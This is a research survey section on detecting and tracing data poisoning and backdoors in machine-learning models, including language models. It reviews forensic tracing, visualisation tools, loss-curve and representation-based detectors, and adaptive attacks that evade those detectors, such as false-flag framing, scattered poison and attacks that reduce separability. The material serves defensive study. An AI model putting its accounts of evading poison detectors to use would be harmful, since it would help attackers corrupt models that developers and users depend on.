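### Poison spread across several contributors

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies a stricter setting, where several organisations train a model together and cryptography hides each one's data from the others. An earlier method for this setting, Camel, makes the model unlearn one organisation's data at a time and checks whether the wrong prediction disappears. This works if only one organisation is malicious, but if two supply the same poison, unlearning either one's data leaves the other's copies in place, so the wrong prediction remains and neither organisation is identified.

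Rose and colleagues also criticise the unlearning step that Shan and colleagues use. They argue that it produces a significantly different result from retraining without the data, and that an attacker could exploit the difference.

UTrace uses GAS rather than unlearning because a sample's cosine similarity to the target doesn't depend on how many copies of the sample exist. Averaging the scores of all of an organisation's samples would hide a small amount of poison. If 5 of its 5,000 samples score 0.9 and the rest average 0.1, the average is 0.1008. UTrace therefore averages only each organisation's k highest scores, which gives this organisation 0.9 when k = 5. A high k would dilute the poison again, while k = 1 would let a single odd sample determine the ranking.

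The organisations may have deleted their data by the time someone notices an attack, so UTrace saves a few checkpoints during training, along with a compressed gradient for each sample, taken from the last layer or two. Rose and colleagues tested it with ten attacks on images, malware and text, with one to four malicious organisations, usually out of ten. They report that it remained effective when the poisoned samples were spread across several malicious organisations.

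### Framing an innocent contributor

An attacker who knows that the developer traces errors could try to get an honest supplier blamed. They might search for an input that the model misclassifies mainly because of that supplier's data, then report the error as an attack. The clean sample at 1 in the nearest-mean example shows that honest data can have this effect.

Shan and colleagues warn about these "false flag" attacks but leave testing them to future work. They expect such attacks to be difficult, because the attacker would need access to the training data, and recommend that a person confirm any finding before the developer acts on it. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports an error is honest, and suggest adding cryptographic commitments to counter false reports. Jia and colleagues also leave specially crafted inputs to future work. The high precision in all these experiments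 therefore applies to attackers who try to evade detection, and may not hold against one who tries to make the investigator blame the wrong culprit.

Hammoudeh and Lowd consider a related attack on the repair process, in which someone adds samples designed to make the defender delete too much clean data. They suggest setting a limit on deletions and requiring a person to investigate if it is exceeded.

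### Failures that nobody has seen

Forensics can't start until someone reports a wrong prediction. If an attacker plants a backdoor and waits, the investigator has nothing to trace until the trigger appears, and by then the harm may already have happened. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ranking can identify a target that nobody has recognised as an error, but only if the target is among the inputs the defender checks, and clean test data would not contain the trigger.

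If several attackers have independently poisoned the same model, Shan and colleagues' method is meant to find only the samples that caused the observed error. Even a successful trace therefore leaves the other backdoors in place.

Some successful attacks don't produce a distinctive error. Jia and colleagues found their method ineffective against attacks that degrade the whole model, because each misclassified input is much like the others. Draganov and colleagues' scattered poison raises a similar problem. It gives a model a preference for Catholicism that shows up across many answers, none of which has to be wrong.

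## Interactive tools for comparing clean and poisoned models

Several research groups have built interactive tools that visualise how poisoned samples change a model, which a list of suspect samples doesn't show. These tools usually compare a poisoned model with a clean one. Developers rarely have the clean model, so in most of these tools the user starts with trusted data, poisons a copy and examines the effect. This is a good way to learn how vulnerable a model is to poisoning, but it doesn't help much in finding poison that is already in a dataset.

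### Rehearsing attacks on a trusted dataset

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2019) describe the most detailed of these tools in *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics*. The user loads a training set and a binary classifier. The system then attacks each training sample in turn, adding poisoned samples labelled with the opposite class and retraining the classifier until the prediction for the targeted sample flips. It includes two published attack algorithms, both for a white-box attacker who can add samples but can't alter or relabel existing ones.

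The targets are training samples, so their correct labels stay in the data and work against the attack. An input from outside the training set wouldn't have that protection, so changing its prediction might take less poison.

The results table has one row per training sample and includes two measures of vulnerability. One is the sample's distance to the decision boundary. Most classifiers have no simple formula for this distance, so the system estimates it by moving a copy of the sample in equal steps along each of several random directions until the prediction flips, then keeping the shortest route. In high dimensions the estimate will usually be too long, because few random directions point almost straight at the boundary. For a flat boundary in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, the shortest of 1,000 random routes would typically be about nine times the true distance. The error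 would be similar for every sample, though, so the ranking could still be useful.

The other measure is the number of poisoned samples a successful attack needed to flip the prediction when that number was not capped. A coloured bar shows the risk level for each poisoning rate: red below 5%, yellow from 5% to 20%, and green above 20%, where Ma and colleagues expect the developer to notice the poisoning.

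The number of poisoned samples needed to flip a prediction depends on the attack as well as the target. In the nearest-mean example, the target at 4.45 is always 0.55 from the clean model's boundary, but flipping it takes one poisoned sample placed at 3, or four placed at 6. A green bar therefore shows only that the built-in attack algorithms need many poisoned samples, and a better attack might need fewer.

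### The linked views

When the user selects a sample and an attack, the system opens five views of the result next to the table:

| View | What it draws |
|---|---|
| Model overview | A radar chart with one line for each model, covering correct and incorrect predictions in each class, accuracy, recall and two other summary scores |
| Projection | A scatterplot that puts similar samples close together, with stripes on those whose prediction changed |
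| Instance attributes | A vertical line for the decision boundary and, for each sample, two circles showing which side it is on in each model and how far away |
| Features | The distribution of each feature in the two classes and in the poison, with the feature's importance to each model |
| Local impact | A network linking the target, the poisoned samples and any other samples whose predictions flipped to their nearest neighbours |

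The local impact view is the only one that shows how much individual samples influence a prediction. Rings around the target show how many of its nearest neighbours belonged to each class before the attack, and how many are poisoned afterwards. Curves run from each neighbour to the sample it affects, and a thicker curve means more influence. To calculate the influence of neighbour z on sample x, the system retrains the poisoned model without z and records the change in probability:

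I(z, x) = |p(x; θ₋z) − p(x; θ)|

Here p(x; θ) is the probability that the poisoned model assigns to its prediction for x, and p(x; θ₋z) is the corresponding probability after retraining without z. The measure is the absolute value of leave-one-out influence, so a thick curve could come from a sample that either supported or opposed the wrong prediction.

The view leaves out any clean sample that kept its prediction and isn't among the nearest neighbours of the target, the poison or a flipped sample, so it can miss samples that influenced the target's prediction. Ma and colleagues used seven neighbours per sample in their case studies. In the nearest-mean example with five poisoned samples at 6, a network with three neighbours per sample would omit the clean sample at 1, although it is the only one whose removal would correct the prediction.

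### A spam filter that misses more spam

Ma and colleagues demonstrate the system on 400 emails from Spambase, a public collection that describes each email with 57 numbers, mostly word frequencies. The sample contained 243 legitimate emails and 157 spam emails, and the filter was a logistic regression. Recall here is the share of spam the filter catches. Sorting the table by lost recall shows which target would do the most damage to the filter as a whole.

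Flipping the first target, email 40, from spam to legitimate took 51 poisoned emails, which is 12.75% of the 400 clean emails, or 11.3% of the clean and poisoned emails combined. The number of missed spam emails rose from 16 to 30, and recall fell from about 0.90 to 0.81. The caught and missed spam add up to the 157 spam emails in the training set, so these figures describe emails that the filter trained on. The effect on new email could differ.

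The attack targeted only email 40, so the other missed spam was a side effect, which the linked views help explain. In the scatterplot, spam and legitimate email overlap heavily, with the poison mixed among them. More than 20 other emails flipped from spam to legitimate, and the instance view shows that most were already close to the boundary in the clean model. Missed spam rose by only 14 emails, so some of the flipped emails were presumably legitimate ones that the clean filter had blocked by mistake.

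In the local impact view, poisoned emails completely surround email 40, and five of them clearly have more influence than the others. The feature view shows that the poisoned emails vary widely in how often they contain the words "will" and "email". Ma and colleagues take this to mean that email 40 uses those words very differently from legitimate emails, so the poisoned emails had to span the range in between.

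An attack on email 80 needed only 29 poisoned emails, equal to 7.25% of the clean data, and cut recall by 0.07. Each poisoned email therefore reduced recall by roughly a third more than in the attack on email 40. The team's security expert was more concerned about this kind of attack, because someone could repeat it against several targets and gradually degrade the filter. The expert suggested monitoring how new emails enter the training set.

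### A misread digit that the scores don't show

The same system showed very different results for a classifier trained on 200 handwritten sixes and 200 eights from MNIST. Ma and colleagues chose image 152, which was the hardest for one of the algorithms to flip. Flipping it took a poisoning rate of 3.5%, or about 14 poisoned images for 400 clean ones, so every image in the dataset was in the red band for that algorithm.

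The poisoned model classified image 152, an eight, as a six, and no other clean image changed class. The two models' lines overlap on the radar chart because one wrong prediction in 400 barely changes the scores. The attack is obvious in the local impact view because poisoned images form a path from image 152 to two genuine sixes.

The instance view also shows that image 152 is just on the wrong side of the boundary, and that the poisoned model assigns its prediction a low probability. The prediction might flip back if the developer later retrained the model with more data. The team's expert thought the image was vulnerable because few genuine images lay near it, and suggested adding verified images or reducing the number of features.

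A user who looked only at summary scores would therefore notice the attack on the spam filter but miss the one on the digits. The other views would let the user find the flipped digit, but only because the system had recorded which image it attacked and which images it added.

### Expert feedback and practical limits

To evaluate the system, Ma and colleagues held a group interview with four experts in adversarial machine learning, one of whom was their collaborator. They explained the views, went through the two case studies and let the experts explore the same datasets. The experts liked checking the whole dataset first and then studying one attack closely. One found the circles on either side of the boundary easier to read than a table of numbers. Another thought that an attacker could also use the influence curves to see which poisoned samples to leave out.

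The interview lasted about 90 minutes, and the researchers often had to repeat their explanations of the symbols and functions during the first hour. The experts gave opinions but didn't complete measured tasks, so the interview provides some evidence that specialists find the system useful but doesn't establish that it helps them understand an attack better than ordinary charts do.

The system is also slow because it has to attack every sample. It took about 15 minutes for 400 samples. A dataset of 50,000 samples would require 125 times as many attacks, and if training time grows in proportion to the data, each would take at least 125 times as long, so the whole calculation would take more than five months. Ma and colleagues suggest testing only a selection of samples and giving up on a target once the cost passes a limit.

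Circles in the scatterplot start to overlap above about 1,000 samples, and the local impact view can handle about 100. The system also doesn't include any defences, so its estimates of the effort an attack requires apply to a developer who trains on all incoming data.

### Why some groups are easier to poison

*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (Rose, Evans and Suya, 2022) is an interactive web article about attacks on whole groups of inputs. It shows two classes of dots separated by a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary is a straight line in two dimensions. The reader clicks on a group of dots and watches the line move as an attack adds poisoned dots. The attack stops when the classifier gets at least half of the group wrong. The animation shows the combined effect of the poisoned dots on predictions, but not how much each one contributes.

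The researchers varied the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. When the classes overlapped or many labels were wrong, the clean classifier was inaccurate and almost any group was easy to attack. When the clean classifier was accurate, a group's position strongly affected how hard it was to attack. A group on the edge of its class was easy to attack because the line could tilt around it without affecting much else. A group in the middle of its class took more than 800 poisoned dots because the line had to pass through many clean dots, whose labels counteracted the poisoned ones.

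The attack steers the model towards a particular classifier that misclassifies the whole group. The best predictor of the attack's difficulty was how much worse that classifier would fit the clean data than the clean model does. The group's size had no clear relationship with difficulty, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the amount of poison needed as proportional to group size. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports the same contrast between datasets, with larger differences between groups when clean accuracy is high.

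Rose, Evans and Suya tested poisoning attacks on a model that used US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They formed 4,338 groups of lower earners with shared characteristics. The clean model misclassified at least half of the people in 1,602 of these groups, which left 2,736 to attack. It correctly classified everyone who had never married and every divorced person in a craft or repair job. Getting the model to misclassify the never-married group took 1,490 poisoned records, but the divorced group took only 281.

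Groups were often easier to attack if they contained a larger share of high earners with the same characteristics, since those records already pull the model towards the answer the attacker wants. But groups with similar shares and sizes and the same clean accuracy could still differ a lot in how easy they were to attack, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

Each census record has 57 dimensions after processing, so Rose, Evans and Suya had to reduce the data to two dimensions to plot it. They used Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along the shape of the data. To colour the background, they picked points on the plot, estimated what record would land at each one, and used the classifier to label that record. As the attack proceeds, the areas that the model labels as high earners grow.

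The effect on the target group was hard to see when the picture included all the records. Drawing only that group made the effect much clearer, but a defender would have to know or guess which group to draw. There were thousands of possible groups, even when each was defined by at most three characteristics.

The article won a Best Submission Award at VISxAI 2022, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI. It covers only linear models, and its creators say it isn't clear how far the results extend to more complex ones. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) have since studied how a model's complexity affects its susceptibility to these attacks.

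### Planting poison in a browser or a simulated network

In *Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks*, Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2020) present a web page where users can build a small neural network and plant a trojan (also called a backdoor) in its training data. The data are orange and blue dots on a plane, and the trojan is a patch of dots with the opposite colour. Users choose from nine arrangements of patches, train one network with the trojan and one without, and can store both and subtract one from the other.

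The calculator also counts how many different on-off patterns the neurons in each layer produce. This count is meant to test whether a network with a trojan uses more of its capacity than a clean one. To stay interactive, the page allows at most six hidden layers of up to nine neurons each. Users can see how a patch of wrong labels bends the decision boundary, but only in networks far smaller than those in commercial use.

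In *Visualizing the Shadows*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulate federated learning with 50 clients, some of which swap labels such as "automobile" and "truck". Five clients take part in each of 200 rounds. To show the effect on predictions, their tool plots the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the affected classes over time. The damage was greatest when the attack began about a third of the way through training. The tool also plots the clients' updates in three dimensions, with orange dots for honest clients and blue crosses for malicious ones.

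In some settings the crosses form a separate cluster, which suggests that a server could identify the attackers without knowing in advance who they are. But the clusters merged both when only 5 of the 50 clients were malicious and when 30 were. In those two cases, a server would have little basis for identifying the attackers without the colours.

### Rewarded restaurant reviews

Some restaurants on delivery apps reward customers for writing positive reviews. Lee, Chun and Jung (2023) treat these reviews as poison and built a tool, *PORDE*, that visualises them so developers can check their training data. They justify the tool by arguing that earlier visual tools hadn't used real-world training data.

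Rewarded reviews are a useful example because they didn't have to be simulated, but they fit the definition of data poisoning only loosely. The restaurant presumably wants more customers and may not care what a model learns, and the customer may mean every word of the review. PORDE shows patterns in the reviews, but its summary doesn't mention comparing models trained with and without the rewarded reviews, so it can't establish how much those reviews change predictions.

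Deciding which reviews count as poison is also hard. *Bias-Free Dataset of Food Delivery App Reviews with Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) contains 128,668 reviews from 136 Korean restaurants that offered a reward for five stars and a photo. Its labels depend partly on whether a review gives five stars. A customer might give five stars to get the reward or because they enjoyed the meal, so a tool that separates the two labels well may only be detecting enthusiasm.

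### From a sentence to its training data

With *LLM Attributor*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), a developer highlights a phrase in a fine-tuned language model's output, and the tool lists the training samples that most raised or lowered the probability of that phrase. It also picks out keywords from those samples and draws a histogram of the attribution scores for the whole training set. In another view, the developer can type an alternative phrase and compare its scores side by side with the original's.

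The tool estimates influence with DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions. Lee, Wang and colleagues found that DataInf worked poorly on free-form prompts because its scores depended on the order of the training samples. They therefore shuffle the data during fine-tuning, save several checkpoints and take the median score. A developer has to plan for this before training because it is hard to add after a problem appears.

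In an example of the tool's use, a fictional developer, Megan, fine-tunes Llama 2 on articles about recent disasters. Her model sometimes produces the claim that directed-energy weapons caused the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii. The tool gives its highest score for that phrase to a social-media post spreading the conspiracy theory. Megan deletes the post, adds reliable articles about the fires and retrains, and the model no longer produces the claim. Because she made both changes at once, the result doesn't establish that the post was responsible, which she could have tested by deleting only the post and retraining.

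In another scenario, a college technologist asks a model what an IPO is and uses the tool to check the answer. He finds a training sample with the same definition and concludes that the answer is credible. This would be dangerous if an attacker had poisoned the data with a false definition, because the tool could show him the attacker's sample and the match would look just as reassuring.

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of tools for understanding language models, calls LLM Attributor a prominent tool for visualising training data attribution. LLM Attributor's scoring method is no longer the newest, but developers can add others. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) have released *Bergson*, an open-source library that includes the attribution methods MAGIC and TrackStar and can handle very large models. It calculates scores, but developers would still have to connect it to a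 visual tool to display them.

The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) has an "influence tracing" feature that searches the training data of OLMo, an open language model, for documents similar to the user's prompt. The search doesn't use the model's answer or parameters, so with the same prompt and document index it would return the same list for a clean model and a poisoned one, even if their answers were completely different.

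### Drawing a dataset as a network

Khodak (2025), a security engineer, presented GraphLeak at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in her talk *Poison in the Wires*. The tool turns a dataset from a CSV or JSON file into a network of linked points and lets the user explore clean and poisoned versions. In another talk, *Good Models Gone Bad*, Khodak used Gephi, a general program for drawing networks, and described unusual clusters and oddly behaving points as signs of tampering.

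These drawings show structure in the data, not influence on a model. A table of emails or images has no links between its rows, so the picture depends on the rule used to create them. Suppose the rule links any two samples no more than 1 apart. The clean data in the nearest-mean example then form two chains, 1–2–3 and 7–8–9. A poisoned sample at 3 with label B stands out because it is linked to A samples. Five poisoned samples at 6 with label B only extend the B chain, which still looks normal even though they move the decision boundary from 5 to 4.375.

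According to the description of GraphLeak for *Poison in the Wires*, another conference presentation (No Hat, 2025), visualising poisoning makes tampered data easier to detect. That could be true for some attacks, but the conference descriptions report no test in which anyone looked for poison without already having the clean version.

Network diagrams make more sense when the data already form a network, such as accounts linked by payments. *Framework GNN-AID* (2025) describes an open-source package for models trained on such data. The package combines attacks, defences and explanations of predictions with a web page for viewing the network.

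### Do the tools help people find poison?

Almost all of these tools either create the poison themselves or start from something that the user already considers suspicious:

| Tool | How the user knows what to look at | Shows influence on predictions? | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' system | The system adds and marks the poison | Yes, by retraining | Two case studies and a four-expert interview |
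| Rose, Evans and Suya's article | The animation marks the poison and the target group | Yes, as a moving boundary | Experiments on attack difficulty, no user study reported |
| Bajcsy and colleagues' calculator | The user plants the trojan | Yes, by comparing two networks | Experiments with the built-in measure |
| Zhang and colleagues' simulation | Colours identify the malicious clients | Yes, through F1 scores; the plot of updates shows structure | Simulated attacks, no user study reported |
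| PORDE | Rewarded reviews count as poison | No, structure only | None mentioned in the abstract |
| LLM Attributor | The user selects a suspicious phrase | Yes, as an estimate | Two fictional scenarios |
| GraphLeak | The user has clean and poisoned versions | No, structure only | None mentioned in the talk descriptions |

*AttributionScanner*, by Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2025), comes closer to what a developer with an unknown problem would need. It is a general model validation tool that searches for groups of samples on which a model performs badly, without requiring anyone to define the groups first. It might reveal an attack on a subpopulation, but it would find no such group for a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't worsen predictions on samples without the trigger.

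A direct test would give two groups of people the same dataset with hidden poison, let only one group use the tool, and compare how many poisoned samples each group found and how many clean ones it wrongly flagged. No study of this kind seems to have been published for any of these tools.

The closest evidence concerns spurious correlations, where a model relies on an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany a label, much as a backdoored model relies on a trigger. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested several kinds of explanation, including rankings of training samples by influence functions. When a model relied on a spurious feature, more samples with that feature appeared at the top of the ranking. But people could notice this only if they already knew the feature and chose the right inputs to investigate.

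The same paper reports a user study in which participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model. Those who didn't know about the spurious feature did not clearly reject the faulty models, whatever type of explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only the people using TCAV, which tests a model's sensitivity to a chosen concept, rejected them. If people react to poisoned models in the same way, a list of influential training samples may not be enough to alert them.

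*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to measure whether explanations contain information about an unknown spurious feature, and argues that some do. The measure doesn't involve human users, who may fail to notice information that an explanation contains, so the two results are compatible.

The explanations may also reveal little about whether a model has been poisoned. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) produced visual explanations of decisions by a clean model and by one that a malicious client had manipulated. The two sets looked nearly the same, so a clean model for comparison would have been little help to someone inspecting them by eye.

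People are better at identifying a trigger when they know that a backdoor exists and have a short list of possible triggers. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested nine methods that generate pictures of what a trigger might look like. Crowdworkers used the pictures to choose the trigger from eight options. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which challenged researchers to improve on those results, gives the success rate to beat as 49%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. In the 2023 study, the workers outperformed an automated judge. Two of the nine methods were unsuccessful, and the researchers recommend using several methods together.

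That task is much easier than finding unmarked poison, because the right answer is always one of the options. Without a list, a person has to recognise the trigger from the picture alone. Reese and colleagues report that such pictures often have no identifiable features, or combine features in ways that people can't recognise. They tried to improve the pictures with an image generator and a written description of the suspected trigger. This made the pictures easier to interpret when the trigger was a small patch, but it worked less well for other triggers, especially a change in the style of the whole image.

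## Plots of a model's internals, and the detectors built on them

Poisoned samples that look ordinary to a person can still stand out inside a model trained on them. Researchers look for them in plots of the samples' representations, plots of each sample's loss during training, and maps of which parts of an input determine a prediction. They have also built automatic detectors that use each of these signals. A detector's error rates are better evidence of how well a signal separates poisoned samples from clean ones than a hand-picked plot is.

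Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, collected the usual plots in a software package for image classifiers, along with 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences. Its analysis module has 18 tools:

| What the tools show | Tools |
|---|---|
| Samples as points on a plane | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Parts of an image that matter to the prediction | Grad-CAM, Shapley value map, frequency saliency map |
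| Behaviour of individual neurons or layers | Average activations, change in activation when the trigger appears, sensitivity (Lipschitz constant), feature maps, the images and classes that activate a neuron most, synthetic images that activate it |
| Shape of the loss around the final parameters | Loss landscape, eigenvalues of the Hessian |
| General summaries | Performance metrics, confusion matrix, image quality, network structure |

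Like most of the interactive tools, the benchmark poisons the data itself, so its plots can mark the poisoned samples. A developer with a suspect dataset couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know which samples were poisoned.

### Representations in two dimensions

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, represents each image as 512 numbers in its last hidden layer, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the two directions in which the representations vary most as its axes. t-SNE and UMAP are instead designed to keep each sample close to its nearest neighbours. They often produce clearer groups than PCA, but the size of a group and its distance from other groups may mean little.

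Activation clustering, a method from 2018, looks for such groups automatically. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which takes the last-layer representations of all samples with one label and tries to split them into two clusters. If they split well, the method treats the smaller cluster as poison and removes it.

Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Madry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), give every sample in a class a score instead:

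score(x) = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

- r(x) is the sample's representation, and r̄ is the average for its class.
- v is the top singular vector of the centred representations, which is the direction of length 1 along which they vary most.

This direction is also the first axis of a PCA plot of the class, so the score is the square of the sample's horizontal distance from the centre of that plot. In the version Alex and colleagues tested, the defender removes the highest-scoring 15% of each class and retrains the model.

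Suppose each representation has just two numbers. A class contains nine clean samples at (0, 1) and nine at (0, −1), perhaps parrots photographed indoors and outdoors, plus two poisoned samples at (5, 0). The average is (0.5, 0). Squared deviations from it add up to 45 horizontally and 18 vertically, so v points horizontally. Each clean sample scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and each poisoned sample scores (5 − 0.5)² = 20.25. Now suppose the class has 98 clean samples, split evenly between the same two positions, and the same two poisoned ones:

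| | 18 clean, 2 poisoned | 98 clean, 2 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Squared deviations, horizontal and vertical | 45 and 18 | 49 and 98 |
| Direction of v | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Score of each clean sample | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score of each poisoned sample | 20.25 | 0 |
| Spectral signatures remove | 2 poisoned, 1 clean | 15 clean |
| Best split into two clusters | 18 clean, 2 poisoned | 49 clean; 49 clean with 2 poisoned |
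| Activation clustering removes | 2 poisoned | 49 clean |

The poisoned samples are as far from the clean ones as before, but the difference between indoor and outdoor parrots now accounts for most of the variation. Both detectors separate the two kinds of parrot and leave the poison in the data. In this example, the poison determines v only if it makes up more than 4% of the class.

The poisoned share of a class can be much higher than the poisoning rate for the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. If an attacker relabels 500 images from other classes (1% of the dataset) as the target class, those images make up about 9% of that class. If the attacker relabels 5,000 (10%), the relabelled images make up half of it. A 15% cut then misses most of the poisoned images, and the smaller cluster may be the clean one. Wu and colleagues found that attacks generally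 became more successful against both detectors as the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 10%. They attribute this to more poisoned samples going undetected.

### Attacks that leave the samples mixed

Both detectors assume separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples occupy different parts of representation space. In 2018, Tran, Li and Madry described their signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks. That description no longer holds, because *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites adaptive attacks from 2023 that reduce the separation and weaken the detectors that depend on it.

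Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that one of these attacks has evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and two more elaborate methods that use representations. In their own test on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 73.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. An ordinary patch trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time at a rate of 1%, so an attacker may have to accept a less reliable backdoor to hide the poisoned samples.

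### Loss over the course of training

A second kind of plot shows each sample's loss across epochs (full passes through the training data). Wu and colleagues found that loss usually falls faster on backdoor samples than on clean ones. The rule linking a trigger to a class is simple, and the backdoor samples' gradients tend to point in similar directions because they all push the model towards the same label.

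Anti-backdoor learning uses this difference. It marks the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs, then makes the model unlearn them by raising their loss. Wu and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label backdoor. All 500 samples it marked were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when the rate was 5%. A clean-label attack alters only images from the target class, so if the rate refers to the whole dataset, 10% would mean that every image in that class was poisoned. The result at 10% may therefore come from an unusually easy case.

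Some backdoors also take longer to learn than clean data. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell more slowly for a small patch trigger, perhaps because random cropping and flipping during training often disturbed the trigger. For Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor that needs very little poison, Gao and colleagues found a higher loss on poisoned samples throughout training, while Alex and colleagues found a higher loss until epoch 10 and a lower one afterwards. A detector that flags only low losses could miss such attacks.

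Alex and colleagues therefore look for curves that are unusual in either direction. Their method, BaDLoss, trains a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs and treats each sample's losses as a vector. It compares that vector with those of 250 trusted clean samples and scores the sample by its average log distance to the 50 nearest. It then removes the 40% of the training data with the highest scores.

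The method removes a lot of clean data. Alex and colleagues planted seven attacks in CIFAR-10 together, poisoning about 8% of the dataset, so at most one in five removed samples could have been poison. The method may also remove too many samples from small classes, whose loss curves tend to be less stable.

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how each sample affects the parameter updates during training and rejects samples with a high estimated risk of being clean-label poison.

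### Turning loss curves into frequencies

Gao and colleagues' detector, Telltale, needs no trusted samples. It has five steps:

1. Train a model normally and record every sample's loss after each epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the loss on validation data levels off, because poisoned and clean samples differ more clearly after that point.
3. Compress each remaining curve with a small neural network to reduce noise.
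4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a curve as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (height) and a phase (timing).
5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.

The fourth step can bring together samples that behave alike at different times. For example, one sample might have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, and another 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Their losses differ at every epoch, but their waves have the same amplitudes and differ only in phase. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, Telltale had a recall of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 0.17%. Without the transform, recall fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%.

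Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with two detectors that both require trusted clean data. CT trains a model on the suspect data mixed with randomly labelled clean samples, so that it struggles to learn anything except the backdoor. ASSET lowers the loss on trusted samples while raising it on the whole dataset, which leaves poisoned samples with a high loss. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, all on CIFAR-10:

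| Test | Telltale | CT | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 95.5%, 0.6% | 12.0%, 8.3% | 90.7%, 1.5% |
| Backdoor that works on only one class, 2% poisoned | 97.6%, 0.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 73.4%, 37.5% |
| Adaptive attack on separability, 0.3% poisoned | 95.3%, 2.0% | 93.5%, 4.9% | 65.3%, 24.6% |
| No poison | –, 1.2% | –, 6.6% | –, 37.0% |

The adaptive attack was built to defeat detectors that use representations, so Telltale's result against it doesn't show how well Telltale would do against an attacker who imitates clean loss curves. Alex and colleagues think such an attack is possible against BaDLoss, though perhaps too laborious to be practical.

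Telltale's recall stayed high at low poisoning rates, but its precision fell. At a rate of 0.05%, only 25 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. Finding 24 of them with a false positive rate of 0.61% also means flagging about 305 clean images, for a precision of about 7%. The paper's abstract is slightly too favourable. It gives a minimum recall of 95.52% and a maximum false positive rate of 0.61% across all evaluations, but recall was 94.65% on a set of spoken digits, and two of the false positive rates in the table are above 0.61%.

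### Why a cluster proves little

A separate group of points on a t-SNE plot may be poison, but it may also be outdoor parrots, blurred photographs or accidental labelling mistakes. t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so it can't distinguish these cases. Clustering algorithms have the same weakness. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with an algorithm that always forms two clusters, the new algorithm flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

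Even Telltale flags about as many samples in a clean dataset as in a poisoned one. Its false positive rate on clean CIFAR-10 implies about 620 flagged images. When 500 images carry a patch trigger, its error rates imply about 584 flagged images, made up of nearly all the poisoned ones and 84 clean ones. A developer couldn't tell from the count which dataset was poisoned and would have to examine the flagged images. In two other tests, the trained model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged, so many of them were probably difficult or mislabelled.

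A plot without a cluster doesn't prove that the data is clean. Gao and colleagues made t-SNE plots of the loss curves for a simple patch backdoor. When they plotted the raw curves, the poisoned samples were scattered among the clean ones. After compression and the Fourier transform, most of the poisoned samples formed a separate group, and all of them did when the researchers also discarded the early epochs. The raw curves already contained the difference, but the first plot didn't show it. A plot of representations could also miss poisoned samples if the developer picks the wrong layer, or if there are only a few among thousands of clean ones.

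A t-SNE plot is still useful for choosing samples to inspect. If the samples in a group share a strange patch or phrase, the developer can remove those samples, retrain and see whether the model stops responding to that feature.

### Several attacks at once

Researchers usually test detectors against one attack at a time, but a large dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues first tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and five on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, each separately. The table shows the average attack success rate after each defence. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and BaDLoss remove suspected examples and retrain the model, while anti-backdoor learning makes the model unlearn them.

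| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 59.5% | 46.9% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 50.9% | 44.0% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 81.3% | 45.5% | 71.0% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 32.7% | 13.1% |

BaDLoss did best of these, but it removed far more data than spectral signatures, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On GTSRB, activation clustering reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 90.4% to 0.2% but barely affected a trigger that blends random noise into the whole image, which still succeeded 97.3% of the time. Even with BaDLoss, the noise trigger succeeded 67.3% of the time.

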